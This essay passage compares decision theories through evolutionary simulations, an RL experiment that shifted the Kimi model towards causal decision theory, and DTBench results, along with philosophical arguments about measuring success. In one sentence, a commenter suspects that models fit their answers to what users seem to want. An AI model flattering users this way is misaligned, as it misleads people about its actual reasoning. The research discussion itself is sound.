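In the first generation, FDT agents earn an average of 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Because agents reproduce in proportion to their earnings, defectors also multiply at first, at the cooperators' expense. Once the cooperators are gone, defectors have lost the agents they could exploit most easily. In an even mix of the two remaining types, FDT agents average about 5.28 and defectors 4.15, so FDT agents take over the population.

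This result depends on the signal. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected like everyone else and spread no faster than the CDT agents. At around 65%, they began to win. With the strong signal, a population of FDT agents is stable against defectors, because they average 6.7 among themselves and a lone defector averages 4.3.

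Topper also started one run with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT still took over within 1,500 generations, which Topper takes to show that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But when Topper switched mutation off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. According to Topper, the FDT agents started cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then everyone defected and selection favored neither type, so the early growth in FDT agents must have come from mutation, which increases the share of any rare type.

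That account doesn't match the stated signal. With a 90% signal and one FDT agent in ten, a player who reads "FDT" should be two-thirds sure that it is true. Cooperating is then worth 4.6 and defecting 4, so the FDT agents should have cooperated from the start, without help from mutation. Topper's formulas give a threshold near one half for a signal of about 65%. Either way, the result for a rare type depends heavily on the experimenter's settings.

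The second game is transparent Newcomb, with boxes worth 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100, and FDT takes over within 100 generations. In six runs with random payoffs and accuracy, FDT quickly took over in three. The agents never meet each other in this game, so the simulation only converts the two averages, which a scorecard would already show, into numbers of agents. Topper hopes that the spread of one-boxers will settle the philosophical dispute, but a causal theorist who accepts that one-boxers end up richer can also accept that they have more offspring without giving up the theory.

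In the third game, each player names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average. A third of the players choose at random. An FDT agent assumes that all FDT agents will name the same number and solves for it, getting 21.05, which is exactly on target in the first round. The CDT agents name 23.68 because Topper has them ignore the other CDT agents when they estimate the average. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

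CDT doesn't require that mistake. It tells an agent to treat the others' choices as independent of its own, but the agent can still include them in its forecast. A CDT agent that correctly predicted the other CDT agents would also be on target. Topper acknowledges that these agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow" and suggests that a better model of them might do better. So the third game mostly compares good forecasts with bad ones. Galeazzi and Galeazzi avoided this problem by giving all their players the same beliefs.

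Leaving out EDT matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where an EDT agent that knew the same facts would cooperate on the same signal, as it does with a twin. The simulation therefore supports theories that take account of correlation over one that ignores it, but doesn't distinguish FDT from EDT. Transparent Newcomb and evidential blackmail would each separate the two. How well the theories do in a population depends on how often the population plays each game.

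The result also depends on whether agents can fake the signal. All of Topper's types reveal themselves with the same reliability. Suppose that a few defectors appear who look exactly like FDT agents. They would play the same role as CDT agents in the anonymous tournament. In a population of FDT agents, such a mimic would average 9.4 while the FDT agents average 6.7, so the mimics would multiply. By Topper's formulas, the FDT agents would keep cooperating until they were down to five-ninths of the population. After that, everyone would defect and get 4.

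Recognition can also evolve without a signal from the experimenter. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied evolving populations that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using 164 strategies, some trained for the purpose. The strategies best at invading a population had been trained to maximise total payoff. Those best at resisting invasion used a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which they recognised their own kind.

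## Training experiments with language models

Evolutionary simulations copy the agents that earn most, and reinforcement learning treats a language model's answers in much the same way. The model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The 2026 forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment of this kind on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers tested whether a model that learns to defect against its own copies also comes to favour CDT in philosophical discussion.

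### Thirty-two disguised dilemmas

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance with the same weights and prompt. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. These are the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by 1. In half the prompts, though, a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2.

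No prompt contains words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. In one prompt, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating.

Kimi gave 16 answers to every prompt at each training step, for a total of 512 answers per step and about 36,000 over the 70 steps that training took to converge. On the fair prompt, Kimi at first wavered for a long time before holding its price, reasoning that an identical model reading the same sheet would do the same. It still held its price at step 35, but slashed it at step 70. At that point, Kimi still noted that the other vendor was identical, but concluded only that both would see that slashing dominates.

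### Why the training favours defection

The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 answers in its group, so each group was a small round-robin tournament. With the payoff of 2 for a lone defector, if $k$ of the 16 answers cooperate, a defector collects $2k$ points in total and a cooperator collects $(k-1)-(16-k) = 2k-17$. The defector leads by 17 points for any $k$, just as any defector led any cooperator by 101 in the tournament of 100.

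In a large group where a share $p$ of the answers cooperate, a cooperator scores $2p-1$, a defector scores $2p$, and the average is $p$. The training reinforces each answer by its score minus the group's average, so answers that score below average become less likely.

| Share cooperating | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Average | Reinforcement for cooperating | Reinforcement for defecting |
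|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Defecting becomes more common at every step, and the average score falls from 1 towards 0. A group produces no change only when all its answers match, because every score then equals the average.

It is tempting to blame the subtraction, since it makes a group of cooperators look no better than a group of defectors. But a reply under the post explains that subtracting the average only removes noise, and that raw scores would push the model towards defection just as strongly on average. The cause is what the training holds fixed. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer cooperates and $q$ the probability that its opponent does. The answer's expected payoff is

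$$2q - p,$$

because cooperating costs 1 and an opponent's cooperation is worth 2. With $q$ fixed, raising $p$ by a small amount lowers the payoff by the same amount. But both players are the same model, so in fact $q = p$ and the payoff is $2p - p = p$, which rises with $p$. Standard reinforcement learning credits an answer only with what that answer changes against given opponents. It therefore improves the model's result in a replacement test while its result under universal adoption gets worse.

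Rewarding the joint result reverses this. Suppose each answer's score is the sum of both players' payoffs, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. A cooperator then averages $1+p$ and a defector $p$, so cooperation scores higher at every $p$. According to one of the replies, AI companies probably use this kind of team reward when they train a model to work alongside copies of itself.

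On the prompts with a prize of 10, however, the average payoff is $9p - 8p^2$ when every copy cooperates with probability $p$. This peaks at about 2.53 when $p = 9/16$, while full cooperation gives only 1, so a joint reward would lead to a mixture of cooperation and defection. The reward that the researchers used still favours defection at every $p$, but if Kimi started by always cooperating on such a prompt, the average payoff would rise at first and then fall to 0.

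Even an EDT agent might defect in these games, because two answers from the same model can differ by chance. Suppose the agent considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. With the smaller prize, cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2/3. An agent that was sure it either always cooperates or always defects would cooperate, while one that had measured its rate exactly would defect, since its move would give it no new evidence about the copy.

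One commenter who generally prefers FDT thinks that FDT, like CDT, should probably recommend defection here. So a model that defects after this training has not necessarily adopted CDT, and Kimi's views on decision theory after the training are more informative than whether it defects.

### Valuing acts or valuing policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had worked out much of the theory five years earlier in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), which studies learners whose environment responds to their policy as well as their actions. In their example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on a trial day prevents accidents with few drawbacks. But once other drivers know that a type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer.

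They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing but not how the agent will choose on a given occasion. The opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, and the other box always contains 5. The agent averages

$$10p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 5p,$$

so it does best by always one-boxing. But at any given $p$, the occasions on which it two-boxes bring in 5 more than those on which it one-boxes. A learner that keeps a running estimate of what each act is worth will notice this and two-box more often, and its winnings will fall from 10 to 5.

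Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the acts it values most, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its acts still look best to an agent that has it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. When both players in a symmetric game have the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when both playing it is a Nash equilibrium, so in the prisoner's dilemma only defection is ratifiable.

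A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the best policy. In a coordination game, a ratifiable policy can be good or bad. If two copies of an agent get 2 each when both choose A, 1 each when both choose B, and nothing when they choose differently, then "always A" and "always B" are both ratifiable. A learner can therefore settle on "always B" and get half of what it could have had, and some learners never settle on a policy.

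The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that explores too little could keep one-boxing forever because it would never find out how much two-boxing pays. Kimi's training had the same limitation, since Kimi learned nothing from groups in which everyone cooperated. The researchers chose prompts on which Kimi cooperated at different rates before training.

Kimi's training also adjusted the probabilities of answers directly, without estimating the value of each act. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to future work, but the calculation with $2q - p$ applies to them in this game. A commenter under the Kimi post makes a similar calculation for Newcomb's problem, with a reward of $10p - x$, where $x$ is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. Since $p$ is the same for every answer in a group, the answers that two-box always score higher.

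A learner can avoid this by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, so they one-box. Another commenter suggests doing something similar with a neural network by randomly changing all the weights, letting each altered model play against its own copies, and keeping the models that score well. Whoever writes the training program therefore makes Greene's choice between varying the act and varying the theory, and that choice largely determines which theory the learner will resemble.

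### From defecting to endorsing CDT

The theory predicts how a trained model will play, but not how it will answer philosophical questions. When the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the original model was. When it didn't name CDT, it mostly chose FDT, UDT or a related theory, and seldom EDT.

They also used DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. It has 537 questions, which the research group Epoch AI describes as mostly original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test skill and have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Guessing gets about 40% of them right. For example, a question may ask what a CDT agent would do in a given situation, which can be answered correctly without accepting CDT. The other 130 questions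 test attitude, such as whether the model itself would recommend one-boxing, and have no correct answers. The researchers could therefore check whether Kimi's attitudes had changed or it had merely become worse at decision theory.

After training, 24 of Kimi's answers to the attitude questions had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. This was a net switch on about 32% of the questions where Kimi had sided only with EDT. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the skill questions correctly. A reply under the post mentions a slight drop in skill that is hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

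Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 8 concerned other situations with several parties, 7 involved a predictor, and 3 involved a stag hunt, a game where cooperating is best only if the others cooperate too. So the change spread well beyond the game Kimi had trained on. DTBench provides much weaker evidence about abstract questions, because only 3 answers to those questions moved towards CDT, and the only 2 answers that moved back were also to abstract questions. The claim that Kimi favours CDT more in abstract discussion is therefore based mainly on the 1,000 direct questions.

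The wording of a question also strongly affected the answers. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, and after training it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, the trained model answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning came to accept the forum's view that cooperation is rational, which would be unlikely if the model had a settled belief in CDT.

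The prompts may also have contributed to the result. Four of them state that the model's choice has no direct effect on the other player's, which is the premise of the causal argument for defecting. Training on the same prompts with a joint reward would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the wording.

The researchers say the result shows only that the effect is possible. They designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on such direct copies of the twin game. More general training with several agents might push models towards CDT more weakly and noisily, though models could get far more of that training. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be, and they say that other training might easily override it.

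*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* proposes a defence, which is to teach the model to pick the policy it would selfishly want all its copies to follow. According to the paper, such a model would always cooperate in these games, leaving no defecting answers for training to reinforce. That is true of the prompts with a prize of 2. With a prize of 10, however, the model would want its copies to cooperate only nine times in sixteen, so many of its answers would still be to defect. The paper discusses this problem for a hypothetical prize of 4, where the best cooperation rate is 75%, and suggests giving the model an outside source of random numbers.

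### What stronger models favour

Stronger models have so far favoured CDT less, although one might expect the most heavily trained models to favour it if training with several agents pushes models towards it. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol their direct question 100 times each, both models chose FDT every time. These models also understand the alternatives. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 answers 98% of DTBench's skill questions correctly. Their index of reasoning ability includes those questions but not the attitude questions.

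The informal survey *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also found that all the models it tried agreed. They one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, the combination that FDT's supporters recommend. An EDT agent that accepts the tickle defence would do the same. One explanation the survey considers is that the models learned from text in which these positions are common.

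Models' opinions about decision theory deserve less weight than expert judgments. A model trained on a lot of pro-FDT writing may repeat it, and a commenter under the Kimi post suspects that models also fit their answers to what users seem to want, since people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it. The Kimi experiment moved a model's opinions towards CDT with 32 prompts and very little change in skill, so a model's view can also depend on features of its training that have nothing to do with the arguments.

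One of DTBench's developers takes the trend as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much training of the kind that would favour CDT. The trend is even less surprising if they mostly reward teams for joint results. Another commenter points out that models' stated views could also differ from their behaviour, and asks for a test of what leading models do when they face such decisions. AI companies have an interest in the answer, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests.

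DTBench can't yet show which alternative to CDT the models prefer, because it labels answers as agreeing with EDT or CDT and has few questions on which EDT and FDT agents would choose differently. The developers would like to add more, such as Parfit's hitchhiker. Until then, a high "EDT" score from a model that names FDT as its favourite theory mainly shows that the model takes correlations into account.

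### Models that read each other's programs

A learner that values only the effects of its own acts can still learn to cooperate if its choices affect its opponent's. When $p$ rises, $2q - p$ rises only if $q$ rises by more than half as much, which is the same threshold as in Todorov and colleagues' work on adjustable settings. The EDT agent also has this threshold in Kimi's games with the smaller prize, where it cooperates only if doing so raises the probability of its copy's cooperation by more than 0.5. Standard training requires a causal link between the moves, but the EDT agent can cooperate even when its move is only evidence of its copy's.

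Language models can create a causal link by writing programs for each other to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of these programs, instead of searching for a proof as FairBot does. Without a proof's guarantee, a player may misjudge what its opponent's program will do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well leading models predict and classify the behaviour of such programs, and compared how the programs fared both in pairs and in evolving populations. The models wrote cooperative programs, programs that maximised their own payoff, and deceptive programs.

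Players who can read each other's code won't necessarily cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues recall that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs instead of moves. If one player's program defects whatever it reads, the other player can do no better than to submit a program that also defects. Two learners that start with such programs would both have to change before either gained anything.

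## Arguments that no neutral score exists

Some philosophers and forum writers think that every comparison of decision theories depends on a choice like the one the training programmer makes between rewarding acts and rewarding whole policies. They think no score is neutral between the theories, even when everyone agrees on the problem, the stakes and the opponents.

### Each theory has its own measure

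Caspar Oesterheld holds that there is no agreed way to tell which of two decision theories does better, even on a single problem.

1. Agents choose before they know how things will turn out, so one theory does better than another in a problem if the act it recommends has the higher expected value.
2. EDT and CDT calculate the expected value of an act in different ways.
3. Where the two theories disagree, each recommends the act with the higher expected value in its own sense.
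4. So each does better by its own measure, and choosing between the measures means choosing between the theories.

Oesterheld suspects that finding a metric is "decision theory-complete", by analogy with complete problems in computer science, which are at least as hard as any other problem in their class. If so, choosing a metric would be about as hard as choosing a decision theory, and it would be fairly easy to match each plausible metric with a theory.

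Counting money instead of expectations doesn't make the score neutral. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up with more money than two-boxers, but each of them also leaves behind $1,000 they could have taken. Both facts are undisputed, and anyone ranking the theories has to choose which one to count.

In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe complains, as causal theorists usually do, that the one-boxer Erica had more money in front of her. The predictor in their game is 90% reliable, so with the usual amounts Erica would find $901,000 in front of her on average and Chloe $101,000. Chloe takes all of her money and Erica takes about 99.9% of hers, so Chloe wins if the score is the share of the available money that each collects.

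To see whether the choice of what to vary already favours a side, one can run each of Greene's three experiments on several problems. The table shows which choice comes out ahead. (It ignores the tickle defence, and in transparent Newcomb the agent sees a full box.)

| What the experimenter does | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking lesion | Evidential blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the act and holds fixed whatever it doesn't cause | two-box | two-box | smoke | refuse |
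| Compares people who act differently, given what they have seen | one-box | two-box | don't smoke | pay |
| Changes the theory | one-box | one-box | smoke | refuse |

The rows show the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT, in that order. Oesterheld is right that, for these four problems, each measure presupposes a decision theory.

The match isn't perfect, though. Greene points out that if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't affect the prediction, so an experiment on that case would test whatever produced the agent. If one changes only the theory and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, but an FDT agent still one-boxes.

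A causal comparison, which holds the world fixed, doesn't always favor CDT either. In Adversarial Offer, the CDT agent loses money on average by buying a box. With the same money in the boxes, it would have lost nothing by declining, and buying the other box would have been better still. Step 3 of Oesterheld's argument concerns the values that agents calculate in advance, which the actual payoffs may not match.

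Even an experimenter who varies the theory has to decide when the experiment starts. A perfect predictor might let every two-boxer play Newcomb's game but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. The one-boxers who play get $1,000,000 each, and the two-boxers get $1,000. If the average includes the agents who weren't allowed to play, one-boxers get only $100 and two-boxers still get $1,000. Greene starts the experiment when an agent can adopt a theory, so the excluded agents count and the two-boxers would win.

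### Whether the theories face the same problem

A different argument denies that CDT and FDT are rivals at all.

1. A decision problem contains at least one agent, and changing the agent changes the problem.
2. CDT takes an agent to be one physical thing, such as the person in this room. FDT takes it to be an algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs.
3. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, CDT therefore considers someone whose opponent happens to think alike, while FDT considers someone who is in both rooms.
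4. Payoffs from different problems can't rank the theories.

On this view, one should first settle what an agent is and then compare theories that share that answer, which would remove much of FDT's lead. If agents are physical things, FDT becomes updateless CDT, which differs from ordinary CDT only in choosing before it observes anything, and that makes no difference in the twin game. If agents are algorithms, EDT does better. In the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent that thinks of itself as an algorithm can reason that someone who smokes by following a decision theory is unlike the smokers in the statistics. It then smokes, as an FDT agent does.

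"Genetic decision theory" is an invented example meant to show that a good payoff in a game with several agents proves little about a decision theory. Its followers take an agent to be a set of genes, so they regard identical twins as one agent with two bodies. When twins who follow it play the prisoner's dilemma, each reasons that both bodies will make the same move, so they cooperate and get 2 each. Twins who follow CDT get 1 each. Genetic decision theory thus "outperforms" CDT in the same way that FDT does, but this doesn't show that an agent is a set of genes.

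But a notion of the agent can lead to wrong predictions about what the twin will do, and we can check those predictions. Identical twins sometimes choose differently. The genetic theorist expects 2 from cooperating, but averages 1.2 if the twin cooperates only 60% of the time and gets 0 if the twin follows CDT. An FDT agent that plays against an exact copy of its program expects 2 and gets 2.

The argument's defenders can welcome this reply, because it makes accuracy the test instead of payoffs. But accuracy doesn't decide between FDT and CDT. A CDT agent that knows it is facing a copy can correctly predict that both will defect and that it will get a payoff of 1, while denying that its own choice determines the copy's move.

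Step 4 is easier to dispute. An observer can record what happens in each room without any opinion about who the agent is, for example that two copies of one program received 2 each and two copies of another received 1 each. The definition of an agent matters when the observer decides what to replace. In the tournament with 99 LDT agents, someone who thinks agents are bodies changes only the last player, and CDT scores higher. Someone who thinks agents are algorithms would have to replace every copy at once, and then LDT scores higher. The disagreement about agents therefore becomes a choice between the replacement test and universal adoption, and the observer can report both.

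*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a forum post by someone sympathetic to FDT, also argues that payoffs aren't the real issue. Almost everyone accepts that the success of FDT agents is a reason to become one in advance. It is less clearly a reason for an AI to refuse blackmail if someone switches it on and blackmails it at once, before it can commit to anything. If the AI is to refuse for the sake of situations in which nobody blackmails it, those situations have to matter to its decision. They might matter if the AI is an abstract computation rather than the particular machine reading the threat. The AI could also care about situations that never arise, but the post dismisses this as a formal trick.

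A commenter objects that poker raises no such questions, even though its equilibrium strategy sometimes requires a player to fold when raising would earn more. The example fails because, at equilibrium, all the moves that a player randomises between have the same expected value against the opponent's strategy, so folding when the randomisation selects it doesn't lower the player's expected winnings.

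### Four meanings of "winning"

People who favour FDT often say that rationality is about winning. Critics of the slogan argue as follows.

1. The advice to adopt whichever theory wins is useful only if "wins" has a definite meaning.
2. On each meaning they can find, too many theories win, or winning isn't what the agent ultimately wants, or it takes some further principle to tell who has won.
3. So winning can't select a theory by itself.

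One of four proposed meanings of "winning" is never choosing a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. Theorems about sure losses show that an agent that avoids them behaves *as if* it had some set of probabilities and utilities. They don't show which probabilities it should have, or that it must calculate with any. An agent could instead keep many probability distributions, reject a plan only if some alternative is better under all of them, and choose freely among the rest. It would also avoid sure losses, as long as it ruled out plans that looked dominated from its earlier standpoint. The CDT agent fails the sure-loss test in the two-day version of Adversarial Offer, but a great many decision rules pass it.

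Someone who is sure to lose money may not be worse off overall. A commenter on the blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines buying a used sedan for $10,000, trading it and $5 for a motorcycle, trading that and $5 for a sports car, and selling the sports car back for $9,995. The buyer has lost $15 but has enjoyed three vehicles.

Winning could also mean doing nearly as well as possible in the long run. Researchers often judge learning rules by whether their average regret shrinks to zero. Guarantees that it will shrink assume that the learner sees its results and can always try again, which isn't true of choices that nobody can undo or whose effects lie far in the future. This measure can also favour the agent that earns less, if regret means the gap between the two acts with the boxes held fixed in Newcomb's problem. In Bell and colleagues' repeated version, a steady one-boxer gets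 10 each round but could have had 15 from the same boxes, so its regret stays at 5 a round. A steady two-boxer gets only 5 but has no regret, because it would have got nothing by taking only the opaque box.

A rule with a good past record will probably work again if the same causes are at work, but someone has to judge whether they are. Trusting one's gut may work well for judging strangers but badly for picking shares. Tit-for-tat won twice but did not win again in a larger field. Deciding which past cases resemble the next one requires beliefs about why the rule worked, and justifying all of those beliefs by their own past success would be circular.

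Finally, people may say that a theory wins when its answer seems right to them. Most people feel that refusing the evidential blackmailer is the winning move, but an EDT agent that has received the message expects to lose less by paying. If an act's consequences make it rational, the feeling that one should refuse doesn't measure those consequences. The critics conclude that choosing a theory also requires principles that don't depend on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

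Some readers object that nobody holds the view under attack, since no one they know of thinks that avoiding sure losses is all there is to deciding what to do. That seems fair about sure losses, but people do use the slogan. Yudkowsky and Soares rank theories by utility achieved, and many people call one-boxing objectively better because one-boxers end up with more. A more serious objection is that the four meanings leave out the one these people have in mind, which is the average payoff of agents who differ only in their decision theory.

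### Greene's case for success

Greene argues at length for defining a successful decision theory as one that produces the best average payoff in a suitable thought experiment.

1. Describe everything in the agent's beliefs that bears on the decision.
2. Construct a situation where those beliefs are accurate, so that what the agent thinks has a 99% chance happens 99% of the time.
3. Work out the average payoff for each theory.

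Nozick originally stipulated only that the chooser has enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't establish what one-boxers earn. Anyone who claims that one-boxers end up richer is also assuming that this confidence is justified.

A suitable experiment also gives agents unlimited time to think and uses only fair problems. Greene compares an unfair problem, in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, to a flu drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the drug, making it look worse than a placebo.

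Greene would judge decision theories by their results first and their axioms afterwards. This approach owes a lot to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Both ways of matching are equally good equilibria, so standard game theory offers nothing better than picking at random, which succeeds half the time. But a large majority of people say heads. If nine in ten do, two strangers match 82% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

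Greene denies the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, arguing that it rewards predicted one-boxing, which is a different condition even if one-boxing is irrational. People who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer. They could change their minds without giving up causal reasoning, because the experiment tests what adopting a theory *causes*. In Newcomb's problem, adopting a theory causes the prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so the successful theory is one whose followers smoke.

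The choice of variable matters outside Newcomb's problem too. Suppose that in Death in Damascus the agent can pay $1 to let a coin choose the city, and that Death can't predict the coin. About half the people who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies, so a successful theory recommends paying. It is less clear whether paying is better when judged by the effects of the act, because going to Damascus after looking at a coin seems to lead to the same outcome as going there without one would have, minus a dollar.

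Greene didn't tailor the measure to a favourite theory. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans it has actually made, so it two-boxes if it is already facing the boxes when it first hears of the predictor. Under Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory, agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, judged by the beliefs they would have had before any evidence. On a causal reading, their choice depends on the probability they would then have given to the prediction still being in the future. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual amounts, they two-box if that probability is below 0.001. Greene thinks FDT might solve this problem, but suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

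None of this shows that the theory is the right thing to vary. Greene varies it on the grounds that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, but no experiment of this kind could establish that, because it is a claim about what rationality is. Schwarz finds the same assumption in Yudkowsky and Soares, who measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A causal theorist can reject this assumption. As a character in the dialogue *Why one-box?* points out, the winnings depend on the agent's type at the time of the prediction as well as on the decision, so it is no surprise if the agent who wins the most isn't the one who makes the winning decision.

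### A standard for acts and a procedure to install

A causal theorist can accept all of Greene's results and even use them. A *standard* of right action is a criterion for what makes an act rational. A *procedure* is a process for making choices, which a person can follow or an engineer can install. Under CDT as a standard, the rational act is the one with the best expected effects. Installing a procedure is also an act with effects, so the standard applies to it too.

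Suppose an engineer who accepts CDT is building a robot, and a predictor will inspect the finished machine before filling Newcomb's boxes. The robot's expected payoff is $11,000 if she installs CDT and $990,000 if she installs a program that takes only one box. Her choice of program causes the difference, so by her own standard she should install the one-boxing program. She can still say that the robot acts irrationally each time it leaves $1,000 behind. For the same reason, if she builds two robots that will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other and wants both to do well, she will make them cooperate.

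People who disagree about the standard will still agree in most cases about what to build. They will disagree when a correlation arose before the decision to build. Suppose the predictor worked out from the engineer's notebooks what she would install, and filled the boxes last year. Her choice can't change what is in them, so CDT recommends installing the two-boxer, much as son of CDT ignores any prediction made before the switch.

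*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes MacAskill's remark that FDT "is not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which he takes to be standards for acts. The post also describes his "Global CDT", which applies the causal standard separately to acts, rules and dispositions. Two-boxing can then be the right act in Newcomb's problem while one-boxing is the right disposition. The post objects that this approach fails in counterfactual mugging if the agent did not anticipate the problem. Once the coin has landed tails, the only effect of a disposition to pay is the loss of $100. That is true, but it counts against Global CDT only for someone who already thinks the agent should pay.

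The post suggests calling the subject "commitment theory". People can resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this resolution takes the Left box in Bomb out of a kind of loyalty to their past self, and doesn't have to call the choice rational. According to the post, nobody has modelled people in enough detail for them to worry much about predictions made before the resolution. That is plausible for people, but less so for a program whose old code somebody has kept.

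Many supporters of FDT don't accept that they have changed the subject. They think a correct standard must endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't endorse its own. Causal theorists think a correct standard must never recommend an act that the agent knows will make things worse, and FDT recommends such an act in Bomb. No standard can meet both requirements in Transparent Newcomb. A person who sees a full box would make things worse by leaving the $1,000, so a standard that meets the second requirement recommends taking it. Before the prediction, however, the same standard would recommend becoming someone who leaves it, so it doesn't endorse its own use.

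Anyone who finds both requirements compelling has to give up one of them or give up the idea of a correct standard. Voting theory offers a precedent for giving up the correct standard. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and few people infer that one method must be correct anyway. A believer in a correct standard can reply that people can have conflicting beliefs about something that exists. For example, someone who thinks a politician is incompetent, and also that he is brilliantly carrying out an evil plan, should drop one of these beliefs, not conclude that there is no such politician. But we have other evidence that the politician exists, whereas the evidence for a correct standard of rational choice is mostly the same intuitions that conflict.

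### Best for what?

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* draws the sceptical conclusion. Its argument has four steps.

1. One theory is better than another if the choices it recommends lead to better outcomes.
2. A physical agent does whatever its makeup and circumstances lead it to do, so asking how it would have fared otherwise means imagining that something was different.
3. One can imagine the difference at many points, such as the moment of choice, the agent's adoption of a theory, the writing of its program, or the programmer's own views about decision theory.
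4. Different points favour different theories, and only a purpose makes one of them the right point to choose.

The post lists eight such questions. For example, taking both boxes is better if a miracle overrides the agent's program at the last moment, since the predictor can't have foreseen it, but one-boxers are ahead in a comparison of actual agents. Arguing about the best decision theory is then like arguing about the best programming language, which depends on the task, rather than the structure of benzene, which has a single correct answer.

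The post introduces "Floating Decision Theory" to show that intuitions about choice are unreliable here. Its followers, when falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building, choose to float to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but it isn't an option. The post argues that Newcomb's problem is similar, because a perfect prediction makes it impossible to do anything other than what one actually does. The comparison seems weak, because people do take either one box or two, whereas nobody floats, and the problem keeps its structure even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. A commenter adds that a theory only needs to deal with the options an agent has, so advice to float if one can is good advice.

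Another commenter prefers a comparison with chemistry. Before anyone knew about elements and molecules, metalworkers, cooks and alchemists had different ideas about materials, each useful for some jobs, and it might have seemed that no account was best. Then someone found an account far better than all of them. Probability theory, utility theory and Nash equilibrium have already done something like this for decision theory, and more such advances may come, which is a good reason not to treat the present list of theories as final. But no discovery could give a theory the top score on every measure in Newcomb's problem, because the measures favour opposite choices.

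The post also compares decision theories to formal models of computation, and nobody calls any of those models the true one. A commenter replies that computer scientists can still prove some models more powerful than others, and expects some decision theories to be "just straight up better" in the same way. Another asks what "better" could mean without a criterion. Models of computation can be compared by which functions they can compute. Hintze's problem class dominance is meant to provide a similar criterion for decision theories, but it uses expected utility calculated before the agent enters the problem, so a causal theorist who judges acts will reject it.

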